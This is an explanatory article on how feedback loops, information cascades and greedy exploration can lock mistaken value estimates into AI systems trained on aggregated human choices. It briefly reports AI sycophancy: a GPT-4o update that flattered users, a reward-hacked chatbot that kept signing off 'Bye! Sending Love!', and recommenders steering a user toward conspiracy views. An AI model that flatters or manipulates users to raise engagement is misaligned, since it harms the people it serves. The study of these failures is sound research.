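# Information cascades when AI systems learn values from aggregated human choices

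## How an AI system estimates values from many people's choices

Many AI systems infer what people value from what they choose. A video site counts which recommendations its viewers click, and a chatbot company asks users which of two answers they prefer. The system combines many such choices into a value estimate, a figure for how much people value each option. That estimate determines what people see next, which affects what they choose, creating a feedback loop. New choices can correct a mistaken estimate, but the loop can also settle into lock-in, a state in which the mistake persists because the loop no longer produces evidence strong enough to correct it. Long before chatbots, economists described a related problem called an information cascade, in which people who can see what others chose may do best to follow them regardless of their own private views. From then on, an observer learns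 nothing new from their choices.

Meta uses a feedback loop to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of the language model behind them. After each release, Meta sampled users' conversations and showed trained annotators pairs of alternative replies, and the annotators ranked the replies by how engaging they were. A second model, trained to predict these rankings, could then score any reply. Engineers trained the next chat model to write high-scoring replies and released it, and its conversations with users were used in the next round. Seven of the eight models released from the public launch in July 2024 onwards raised engagement in week-long randomised comparisons, and the best raised the measure of engagement depth by 19.4%.

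Talking to an AI can also change the choices that AI systems later learn from. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner for five minutes regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI (ChatGPT or Claude) chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift appeared even among people who had initially asked for a human. A system that learned from the later choices would estimate different preferences for the two groups, even though the difference came from the partners they were randomly assigned.

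### From votes to scores

The usual tool for turning choices into a value estimate is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score, s, and sets the chance that someone picks A over B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two options have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose either one. If one option leads by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a model fitted this way "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

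Suppose answer A beats answer B by 20 votes to 10, and B beats answer C by the same margin. Odds of two to one correspond to a score difference of ln 2, about 0.69, so A's score is 1.39 above C's, and the model predicts that A would beat C by 24 to 6. If people then compare A with C and A wins by only 20 to 10, no set of scores reproduces all three results. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Here it puts each answer about 0.47 above the next, which gives A a 61% chance against B and a 72% chance against C. These scores reproduce A's total of 40 wins but not the result for any individual pair.

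Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the large AI companies have used to train their chatbots to suit people, does this with a neural network in place of the three numbers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People see two answers to a prompt and say which they prefer. Engineers use these votes to fit a reward model, a network that scores answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Because the network generalises, a few thousand votes about some answers set the scores of millions of others. The method also assumes that, apart from noise, everyone's votes reflect a single true reward function. When raters have different values, this assumption is false, and fitting the model merges their values by a rule that nobody openly chose.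 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the pooled score depends on how the company sampled the comparisons and which loss function it minimised.

Recommender systems rest on a similar inference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace it to revealed preference, the economists' idea that a person's choices show what they want. Many recommenders promote the items a user is most likely to engage with, on the presumption that these are the most rewarding. The general formula makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, from random choice at β = 0 to almost no errors when β is large. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

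Choices alone determine only the product of β and U, so a lopsided vote can come from a strong preference or from a weak one that people act on very consistently. It can also come from something outside the model. If a "most popular" label turns an even split into 95 to 5, the fitted model gives the labeled answer a lead of almost 3, the same as if people truly found it much better.

### What correlation costs

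To fit the scores, the statistician multiplies the probabilities of the separate votes. This is valid only if the votes are independent given the scores, meaning that one person's vote doesn't help predict another's once the quality of both answers is known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions and adds that they often fail in practice. Agreement violates the assumption when people all pick A because they saw the same ranking, but not when they all pick A because it is plainly better.

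Survey statisticians worked out the price of such dependence decades ago, since neighbours tend to give similar answers. The average of n independent votes has the variance of one vote divided by n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the shared part does not average away, and the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent choices that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

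$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With 10,000 votes and a correlation (r) of 0.01, too small to notice in any two people, the effective sample size is about 99. On an evenly split question, the margin of error widens from one percentage point to ten. Collecting more votes barely helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, which is 100 here. Going from 10,000 votes to 10 million would increase it by less than one.

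Measured correlations can be far higher than the illustrative 0.01. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 items, each asking how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not have raised that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time; nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. These results do not carry over to people's tastes, because the study tested language models on questions that have a majority answer. They do matter for training, since developers also use panels of AI judges to decide which examples enter the preference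 data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines this case.

The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of votes, which is rarely true because users who saw the same version of a product last week will resemble each other more than strangers do. It also deals only with noise. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists errors that a bigger sample does not reduce, including the tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes, the tendency to favour the first item on a list, and differences between people who respond and people who don't. A feedback loop can turn noise into this kind of error. If the system's own earlier output influences all the votes, their shared error will favour whatever the system already rated highly.

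### Three failures

Suppose an assistant can answer warmly or bluntly, and its value estimate favours warmth by mistake. The mistake could survive in three ways.

A user's choice may not reflect their private signal, which is what they know or feel about warm and blunt answers before seeing what others chose or what the system recommends. If the screen marks the warm answer as popular, a user who leans slightly towards the blunt answer may sensibly defer, and their vote then reflects the label rather than their private signal. Herding theory describes when such deference becomes a full information cascade.

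Evidence can also be missing because nobody tries the alternative. If an assistant always answers in the higher-scoring manner, a policy called greedy choice, it stops writing blunt answers, and people no longer vote between the two manners. The missing evidence was never produced, rather than hidden. Producing it takes exploration, which means sometimes giving the answer that looks worse to learn how good it is. Experimentation theory studies who should bear the risk of getting a worse answer.

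Finally, the system may have changed what people prefer. After months of warm answers, people may come to want warmth, which would make an initially wrong estimate accurate. Several recent mathematical models include changing preferences in the feedback loop.

Asking people individually and in private would in principle distinguish these failures. A user who had deferred to others would state the opinion they had withheld. A user who had never received a blunt answer would have no opinion of blunt answers to report. A user whose taste had changed would still sincerely ask for warm answers.

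Real cases are harder to interpret. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had wanted a human but got the AI ended up believing it was as emotionally supportive as people who chose the AI had believed at the start. They seem to have learned from trying it that it was better than they expected. The team also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily, and preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only when the conversations were personal. This may have happened because only a personal conversation shows people what a chatbot can do with personal matters, or because people grew attached, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

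### What makes a value estimate mistaken

Predicting what people choose is the weakest test of an estimate of their values, and a system that learns from those choices can pass it almost perfectly and still go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. Training a chatbot to raise the score increased hearts by as much as 28% in live tests, but too much of this training produced a chatbot that kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update partly trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports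 that users in the trial group seemed to like the update, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

A much stronger standard compares the estimate with people's ideal preferences, those they would have if they were rational and fully informed. Li (2026) argues in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that actual preferences fall short of this standard because people can be misinformed and because people in narrow circumstances may adapt their wishes to what they can get. But nobody can observe ideal preferences, so nobody can check an estimate against them.

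A workable benchmark between the two is what the same people would choose independently and with experience of the options. People choose independently when they use their private signals without seeing others' choices or the system's output. This prevents deference, while experience ensures that they have tried the options. Experimenters can approximate both conditions.

People's ratings of a chatbot can change as they use it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal workings to make it seek a personal relationship more or less strongly, then had 2,028 British adults talk to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the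 twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness never differed much. Developers who ask people to vote on a single answer collect roughly these first impressions, which would have overrated relationship-seeking.

Independent choices are not always wiser, however. Someone who follows a better-informed friend chooses well, and people who never consult each other can also share a weakness. In the experiments behind *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, all without copying one another. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) doubt that people even have preferences free of outside influence for a system to recover. People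 judge the same medical treatment differently when a doctor quotes the survival rate instead of the mortality rate, so asking people what they prefer already influences their answers. Schools and public-health campaigns also change preferences on purpose, often with good reason.

This objection is partly wrong. The benchmark measures what choices reveal, and the person who follows a friend chooses well but adds no evidence about the option. If everyone did the same, they would all repeat the friend's error. The point about flattery is correct. Acting on an estimate can serve people badly even when the estimate matches what they choose independently and with experience. This is a reason to treat the benchmark as a test of whether the loop has learned people's preferences, and to argue separately about whether to satisfy them.

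Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which preferences should count when an AI system can change them. They extend the standard mathematics of sequential decisions so that how a person scores outcomes depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would want it never to do so, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to do so, which means no policy is best by both standards.

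A recommender trained to collect clicks over time in effect adds up Bob's approval at each moment. The first exposure loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system instead scores everything by Bob's initial preferences, and he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned them, its best policy is to draw him back whenever he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Here Bob's preference stays fixed, whereas in the lock-in defined earlier a mistaken estimate does. Retraining on fresh feedback may not undo it, since Bob would repeat his earlier answers.

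They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or forbids too much. The most cautious rule allows a system to act only if every version of the person who could result would think the outcome at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, this means the system can only do nothing. The payoffs alone also don't determine which version of Bob to trust, since the influence can seem welcome in a different situation with the same payoffs, such as a piano teacher with a reluctant pupil.

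Using independent, experienced choice as the benchmark gives priority to the preferences people have when the system hasn't influenced them. That is a value judgment, and those preferences aren't guaranteed to be good. The two conditions, independence and experience, can also conflict. People can watch two films without a recommender's help and then choose between them. But when the option is the AI itself, such as four weeks with an AI companion, they can't experience it without being exposed to its influence. Someone then has to decide how much exposure counts as experience, and the same estimate may be mistaken under one reasonable threshold but not under another.

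## Herding theory: how a few early choices hide what later people know

Two papers from 1992 showed that sensible people can follow others even when their own private information points the other way. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Abhijit Banerjee independently reached much the same conclusion.

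Banerjee's paper opens with diners choosing between restaurants A and B, an example that Eyster and Rabin (2010) retell in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each diner has an equally reliable private tip and can see where earlier diners went. If the first diner goes to A, the second infers that the first had a tip for A. Even if the second diner has a tip for B, the two tips cancel, leaving the original 51%, so the second diner also goes to A. Everyone else does the same, even if every tip after the first is for B.

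### The simple binary model

The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a "simple binary model". In terms of the earlier example, an assistant comes in a warm and a blunt version, one of which gives everybody better advice. At the outset, each is equally likely to be the better one. People choose in turn, and each has a private signal that points to the better version with probability p, above one half. The signals are independent, given which version is better. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals, and wants only to pick the better version. Someone who finds the evidence exactly balanced follows their own signal.

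Let p be 0.7. Ada goes first and has only her signal, so her choice reveals it. Say she picks warm. Ben goes second and infers that her signal favoured warm. If his signal also favours warm, he picks warm. If it favours blunt, the two signals cancel and he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his signal too.

Suppose Ben also picks warm. Cleo, the third person, now knows of two signals for warm. Each multiplies the odds by 7/3, so before she consults her own signal the odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%. If her signal favours blunt, the odds fall to 7 to 3, which still favours warm. She will pick warm whatever her signal, which puts her in an information cascade. Dan, the fourth person, can work this out, so he learns nothing from Cleo's choice. He has the same evidence from others that she had, so he picks warm too, as does everyone after him.

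Had Ada and Ben disagreed, their signals would have cancelled, leaving Cleo in Ada's position and Dan in Ben's. The sequence therefore runs in pairs. A pair that agrees starts a cascade, and a pair that splits leaves the next pair to start afresh. Both members of a pair are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², so the chance that the first agreeing pair is wrong is

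$$P(\text{wrong cascade}) = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

At p = 0.7, this probability is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%, which is lower than the 30% error rate of a person deciding alone. But 100 people who pooled their signals would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

Cascades start early. A pair makes opposite choices with probability 2p(1 − p), never more than one half, so the chance that no cascade has begun after twenty people is below 0.1%. On average, fewer than four people act on their own signals before a cascade begins, however weak those signals are. More information is wasted when signals are weak. At p = 0.51 a cascade is right only 52% of the time, so even a version chosen by a million people may have only a 52% chance of being the better one, although their million signals combined would have been enough to identify the better version.

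The 15.5% figure depends on how people break ties. In the 1992 paper, people toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade at p = 0.7 to 24.7%. Under that rule, Ben might pick warm because his signal favoured it, or because his signal disagreed with Ada's and the coin came up warm. Their matching choices therefore give Cleo less evidence than two signals would, but she still does best to follow them.

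A public hint can also make people's choices less accurate, even if the hint is better than any one person's signal. Suppose that before Ada chooses, the company labels one version as recommended, and the label is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than Ada's own signal. She follows the label, and so does everyone after her. Their choices reveal nothing about their own signals, and everyone is right 71% of the time. Without the label, people in a cascade would have been right 84.5% of the time. A slightly better-informed person who chooses first has the same effect. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority, and Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this order limits the undue influence of senior judges.

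### A system that reads the record

Suppose an AI system has to estimate from the record which version is better, and the record shows 100 people in a row choosing warm. If the system knows how they decided, it counts the first two choices and ignores the other 98. Its effective sample size is two, and it should be 84.5% confident that warm is better. Its confidence should be the same after 10,000 identical choices, or after 99 choices for warm and one for blunt. In this model, the one person who chose blunt must belong to a first pair that split, and those two choices cancel out.

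A system that treats the 100 choices as independent multiplies the odds by 7/3 for each choice, which gives odds of more than 10³⁶ to one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood to a vote of 100 to 0 has no finite estimate, because a larger gap between the two options' scores always makes the votes more probable. Both methods would favor the wrong option just as strongly in the 15.5% of cascades that are wrong.

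Eyster and Rabin studied people who make this mistake about each other. Their naive herders understand that earlier choices reflect private signals, but overlook that the earlier choosers were also copying. In the binary model, their choices don't reveal the error, since naive and rational people both follow the herd. Only their beliefs differ, because the naive herders approach certainty as the run of identical choices grows.

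In richer settings the error changes behaviour too. In Eyster and Rabin's model, each person states a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so a rational successor can recover all the earlier evidence from the latest statement. Rational people learn the truth in the long run. A naive third person counts Ada's signal twice, once from her own statement and once from Ben's, which already includes it. The fourth person counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. In the simulations, about 11% of naive sequences ended in near-certainty about the wrong answer. By the tenth person, only 0.2% of rational people were as confidently wrong. Sánchez Peña's *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (2026) repaired a gap in the original proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty, without changing the result.

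Herding alone can't produce frequent, confident error. Eyster and Rabin prove that someone who starts from even odds and updates correctly can be at least 99% sure of a false answer no more than about 1% of the time, no matter whom they observe. Rational cascades are often wrong because the people in them are unsure. When a value estimate is often wrong yet held with high confidence, the evidence has been misread.

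It is less clear how well naive herding describes people. Eyster and Rabin call their model an extreme simplification, and laboratory subjects tend to give others' choices too little weight. But the model is a quite literal description of a statistical system that treats votes as independent.

### How far the result reaches

In the binary model, no one ever gets a signal strong enough to defy the crowd. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (circulated in 1996, published in 2000), Smith and Sørensen proved that wrong herds can arise if and only if private signals are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how sure a signal can make anyone. If signals are unbounded, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to break any mistaken run, and later people will understand why. Smith and Sørensen also distinguished herds from cascades: a herd must eventually form in their model,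 but it can form without anyone being in a cascade, because each person would have deviated if their signal had been strong enough.

However, it can take a long time for someone to go against a wrong crowd. In one unbounded example from the 2021 survey, a person's private signal can be arbitrarily strong, but strong signals are rare. If the record makes the wrong version look 99% likely, about one person in 50 has a signal strong enough to go against it. At 99.9%, about one in 500 does. No data could distinguish signals that are extremely rare from signals that never occur, so for a real product it is more useful to ask how many people will follow the crowd before somebody has good enough reason not to.

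Unbounded signals become a demanding requirement when there are more than two possible truths. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2021) show in *Observational Learning with Ordered States* that a weaker condition is enough when the possibilities have a natural order and people's preferences respect it. Signals with ordinary bell-shaped noise satisfy this condition. That is encouraging for questions whose answers are a matter of degree, such as how warm an assistant should be.

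All this assumes that getting a private signal takes no effort. If Ben has to make even a little effort to get his, perhaps by reading two long answers carefully, he won't bother, since he can copy Ada and be right just as often. Everyone after him reasons the same way, so the whole record contains only Ada's signal. A similar problem arises when signals are unbounded, because once the crowd's choices are informative enough, checking for oneself is no longer worth the effort.

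Giving people more possible answers helps more reliably. If people stated probabilities instead of picking a side, Cleo would say 70% with a blunt signal and 93% with a warm one, and Dan could tell which signal she had. A cascade can still form if the scale is capped. If it ends at 75%, for example, people soon give the top answer whatever their signals. Star ratings have this weakness because they stop at five stars. Even a few more options make wrong herds rarer. Eyster and Rabin calculate that if the strongest private signal makes someone 95% sure, the probability of a wrong herd is at most about 5% with two available actions. With four evenly spaced actions, their formula gives about 1%.

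The payoff matters as well as the number of options. In Banerjee's formal model, people can choose any point between 0 and 1, but only one point earns a reward, and a near miss earns nothing. Some people have no signal, and the others can't tell whether theirs is exactly right or pure noise. Nobody gains by shifting a little towards their own signal, so people copy a predecessor's point exactly and wrong cascades return. Adding an option can also backfire if it is an attractive compromise that everyone settles on too soon.

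People can still herd on the worse option when they see how earlier choices turned out. In one case the survey describes, option A pays either 1 or −1, option B pays either 2 or −2, and everyone sees the payoff of any option that somebody tries. Once A has paid 1, nobody will try B unless they think it is more than 75% likely to be good. People can therefore settle on A forever, even if B would have paid twice as much. More accurate reviews can raise the chance of a wrong cascade, because one convincing review of the first option discourages people from testing the other.

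People often see results without seeing the choices that led to them. A parent may know that few local children are ill, but not whether this is because the disease is mild or because most families vaccinated. In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) find that accurate private signals can make learning fail in such cases. People with weak private signals act mostly on public information, so others can guess what they did and learn from the result. Strong private signals make people's actions hard to guess, which leaves the results ambiguous. Danenberg and Wolitzky suggest that personalised news and social media feeds could have this effect.

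So far, everyone has wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that half of people want long answers and half want short ones, and they are unsure which of two assistants, A or B, gives longer answers. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and nobody can see who wants what. If A's answers are longer, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second choose A. If B's are longer, the percentages swap. A gets 50% of all choices either way, so nobody can tell from the record which assistant gives longer answers, even though every person used their signal. Smith and Sørensen found that when people have different preferences, learning can stall like this permanently, with each group still split between the two actions. A system that knew which users wanted long answers could count the groups separately and learn at once which assistant gives them.

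Learning can also succeed when people's tastes differ. *Social learning with private and common values* (2006) combines a personal component of value with a shared one and finds that people eventually learn the truth, though their beliefs may stay wrong for a long time before shifting suddenly. When tastes vary enough, some people are always close to indifferent, so their choices still depend on their signals. If value is purely personal and people know what they like, they have no reason to copy others. Cascades are therefore a much smaller threat to a value estimate when people simply enjoy different things than when they are unsure about the shared component, such as whether a warm assistant gives sound advice.

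### Small shocks and overconfident readers

A rational cascade is easy to end. Suppose 100 people have chosen warm, and then a public test exactly as reliable as one person's signal favours blunt. The test cancels one of the two signals behind the cascade. If the next person's own signal favours blunt, the evidence is balanced and they follow their own signal, so choices become informative again. If people instead break ties by flipping a coin, a weaker test is enough (one that is right 57% of the time at p = 0.7), because the two original choices contain less evidence than two signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this fragility. Conformity that comes from punishment or from wanting to fit in, by contrast, grows sturdier as more people join.

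Because cascades are fragile, mistaken ones don't have to last. The 1992 paper models sequences of 1,000 people whose private signals are each correct with probability p = 0.75. Public news arrives at random, and each item is as reliable as one private signal. Without news, the correct cascade is in progress at the end of the sequence 81% of the time. An average of one news item per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

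All of this depends on people knowing how little information the herd's choices contain. Naive herders who have watched 100 people choose warm believe they have seen 100 signals. They look the same as rational herders until a public signal arrives, but it would take 99 opposing public signals, rather than one, to make the next person's own signal matter. After 10,000 choices, it would take 9,999.

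If the people are rational and only the AI system is naive, the public test breaks the cascade. People start using their own signals and may soon settle on blunt. The system counts each new choice of blunt as one vote against its 100 for warm, so its estimate switches to blunt only after about 100 more people have chosen. After a herd of a million, it would take about another million. The estimate recovers only because the system overcounts the new herd as badly as it overcounted the old one. It may not recover if people also see the estimate and accept its confidence as justified, because a single public test is then unlikely to change their minds.

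*Informational Herding with Model Misspecification* (Bohren, 2014) analyzes a model in which some people see earlier choices and others choose on their private signals alone, and nobody can tell which is which. The independent choosers keep supplying fresh evidence, so people who know roughly how common they are eventually learn the truth. People who greatly overestimate the number of independent choosers can become certain of the wrong answer. Those who greatly underestimate it never settle on an answer, because they dismiss a long run of matching choices as copying and then let a few dissenters change their minds. An AI system that discounts its record of human choices too heavily can therefore go wrong too, though a moderate error in either direction does no lasting harm.

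People can also misjudge how good other people's private signals are. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) finds that a group does better when its members slightly underrate each other's signals, and worse when they overrate them or underrate them too much. Someone who slightly underrates others' signals relies on their own for longer, which gives later people more to learn from.

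In Bohren's model, the timing of public information meant to correct a mistaken herd matters when people mistake copying for independent judgment. Every further choice then strengthens the false belief, and the same announcement has less effect the later it comes. If people read the record correctly, the timing makes no difference to what they believe in the long run. Bohren's example is parents who refuse a vaccine partly because they see others refusing. A health campaign has the best chance of changing their minds if it starts immediately and repeats its evidence often.

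## Experimentation theory: why people stop testing alternatives, and how to induce them to

In the simple binary model of herding, a planner who could read everyone's private signals would only have to add them up. Experimentation theory deals with evidence that nobody has yet. In its models, every past result is public and nobody holds a private signal, but people can still settle on the worse option. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) draw the same contrast in *Bandit Social Learning*, where even a planner who knew everything anyone had learned would still have to explore.

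The standard model is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each of two options, or arms, has a fixed but unknown success rate. In each round somebody picks one arm and sees whether it succeeds, but learns nothing about the other. An early motivation was medical trials, where doctors want to find the better treatment while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible.

Suppose an assistant's blunt answers solve a user's problem 60% of the time and its warm answers 40% of the time. A tester has tried each manner once. Every later user sees all earlier results and makes the greedy choice, picking the manner with the higher success rate so far. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that the tester's blunt answer failed and the warm one succeeded. In that case, the observed success rate for blunt answers is 0%. The rate for warm answers drifts down from 100% towards 40% as more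 users try them, but it can never reach 0% because it includes the tester's success, so nobody asks for a blunt answer again.

Ties make the failure more likely. In 24% of cases, both test answers fail. If users then pick at random until something works, the warm manner succeeds first in 40% of those cases, which adds 9.6 percentage points. This brings greedy users' chance of settling permanently on the worse manner to at least 25.6%. With a million users, settling on it would mean about 200,000 fewer solved problems.

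These users estimate the success rate of warm answers correctly, but they wrongly rate blunt answers at 0% after a single trial. The mistake persists because they all then avoid blunt answers and get no evidence that would correct it. This lock-in occurs without any copying, hidden information or change in taste.

### How often greedy choice fails

More testing at the start helps less than one might expect. If the tester tries each manner ten times, the chance that all ten blunt answers fail is only about one in 10,000. But greedy choice can still fail after much milder bad luck. Blunt answers succeed in three or fewer of their first ten trials 5.5% of the time, and the observed success rate of warm answers has about an even chance of staying above 30% forever. The combination of these two events alone gives a failure probability of nearly 3%.

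Banihashem and colleagues prove the general result using the same two chance events: the good option starts poorly, and the bad option's record never falls low enough for people to switch back. If each option starts with N₀ trials and their success rates differ by no more than about 1/√N₀, the probability that greedy users never choose the better option is at least on the order of 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the initial trials therefore only halves this lower bound. When the difference is much larger, the initial trials usually reveal the better option. If users never choose the better option, regret (the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option) grows in proportion to the number of users. With a good exploration algorithm, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

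Real people aren't perfectly greedy, so the 2023 model lets each user judge an option by any number in the range

$$\hat{\mu} \pm \sqrt{\eta / n}$$

where μ̂ is the option's average result so far, n is the number of times people have tried it, and η sets how far a user may stray from the average. Greedy users have η = 0. Optimists judge each option by the top of the range and pessimists by the bottom. The range also allows for people who give more weight to recent results or who sometimes choose at random. The lower bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as η grows, but for any fixed η it stays above zero however many users arrive. Pessimism is no protection at any strength: it leaves the lower bound about where it is for greedy users.

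Optimists do help, even a few of them. A rarely tried option has a wide range, so its upper end is high and optimists keep testing it. Once they have produced enough results, everyone else can see that it is better. If a fraction q of users are optimists, then for a given difference between the options the regret after T users is at most of the order of

$$T e^{-c\eta} + \frac{\eta}{q}$$

where c is a positive constant. If only one user in a hundred is an optimist, the second term is a hundred times larger than if all of them are, but it doesn't grow with T. The first term does, and it depends on how optimistic these users are, not on how many there are. To keep it small, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of users. Ordinary, moderate optimism therefore leaves some chance of permanent failure in a very large population, while a small group of extreme optimists removes almost all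 of it. Few people are that optimistic by temperament, but a company could write the same behaviour into its software.

A related result holds without any initial trials. Suppose people expect, correctly on average, that warm answers succeed 60% of the time and blunt ones 50%. Then there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries a blunt answer. The expected lead of warm answers starts at 10 points, and new results move it up and down, but its average stays at 10. Greedy users try a blunt answer only once the lead has fallen to zero or below. Cases in which that happens add nothing to the average, so the cases in which nobody ever tries a blunt answer must contribute at least 10 points. Since the lead can't exceed 100 points, those cases must have a probability of at least 10%. In some of them, blunt answers would have been better.

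Greedy choice can work when users differ. Someone with a technical problem may ask for a blunt answer for their own benefit, which produces evidence about bluntness that others can use. But people with different problems must be able to learn something about their own case from that evidence. The proofs that Banihashem and colleagues review therefore assume that users vary enough and that a known structure links one user's results to another's, usually that payoffs depend linearly on users' observable characteristics. The paper describes these assumptions as very strong. Greedy choice also does well when a very large number of options are almost as good as the best, since users who settle on one of them lose little.

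### When each person makes several choices

Someone writing a CV with a chatbot may try several prompts and keep the best result, which gives them their own reason to test something unfamiliar early on. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) study whether a little exploration by every user adds up to enough to prevent failure, and find that it usually doesn't. Repeated use of an AI is one of the motivating cases in their paper, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*.

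In their model, each user sees the full record, makes a fixed number of choices in a row and leaves. A person who returns months later counts as a new user, because people plan more within a burst of activity than across bursts. Users may care about the total of their results, the best one (as with the CV) or the worst one (as with a self-driving car that must not crash). Every attempt takes a little effort, and users can skip a turn. However many choices each user gets, people will, with positive probability, try the better option only a few times and then abandon it for good. If the effort per attempt is small enough, expected regret again grows in proportion to the number of users.

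Suppose everyone knows that warm answers work 55% of the time but knows nothing about blunt ones, so any success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. A user who has two choices and wants as many successes as possible has a slight incentive to try a blunt answer first. If it fails, the estimate for blunt answers drops from 50% to 33%. For the next user, even a success would raise the estimate only to 50%, still below 55%, so another test couldn't change their second choice and isn't worth making. If blunt answers really work 70% of the time, the first test has a 30% chance of failing and ending exploration.

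Users with five choices are harder to discourage, but four failures in a row would be enough, because four later successes would bring the estimate back only to 50%. The probability of four failures in a row is 0.8%. The 2026 paper's lower bound on the failure probability also shrinks exponentially with the number of choices, and how quickly the true probability falls is an open question. The theorem therefore proves that failure is possible in long sessions, but not that it is likely.

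In some settings, users explore enough. If every option always gives the same result, and each user gets two tries and cares only about the better result, the first user tries both options and solves the problem. If attempts are mandatory and carry no penalty, and only the best result matters, a user who has already succeeded has nothing left to gain or lose. That user may then pick at random, which keeps producing evidence about both options.

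### Waiting for others to experiment

People who expect to keep choosing for years have more reason to explore, but if they can see each other's results, they also have a reason to wait. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the bandit problem to this case. The information from a trial is a public good: everyone benefits from it, but only the person who makes the trial risks a worse result, so each would like the others to go first.

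*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) gives a version with exact solutions. In one example, health authorities decide how many patients should receive a new drug. The established drug is the safe option, with a known payoff of s per unit of time. The new drug is risky because it is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A good drug produces successes at random moments, worth an average of g per unit of time, with g larger than s, while a bad drug never produces any. The first success anywhere therefore proves that the new drug is good, and every period without one makes all the authorities a little less hopeful.

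If N authorities cooperate to maximise their joint payoff, they should stop trials once the probability that the new drug is good falls to

$$p^*_N = \frac{\mu s}{(\mu + N)(g - s) + \mu s}$$

where μ is the rate at which the authorities discount the future divided by the rate at which a good drug produces successes. A small μ means that people are patient or that successes come quickly. Setting N = 1 gives the stopping point for a single authority on its own.

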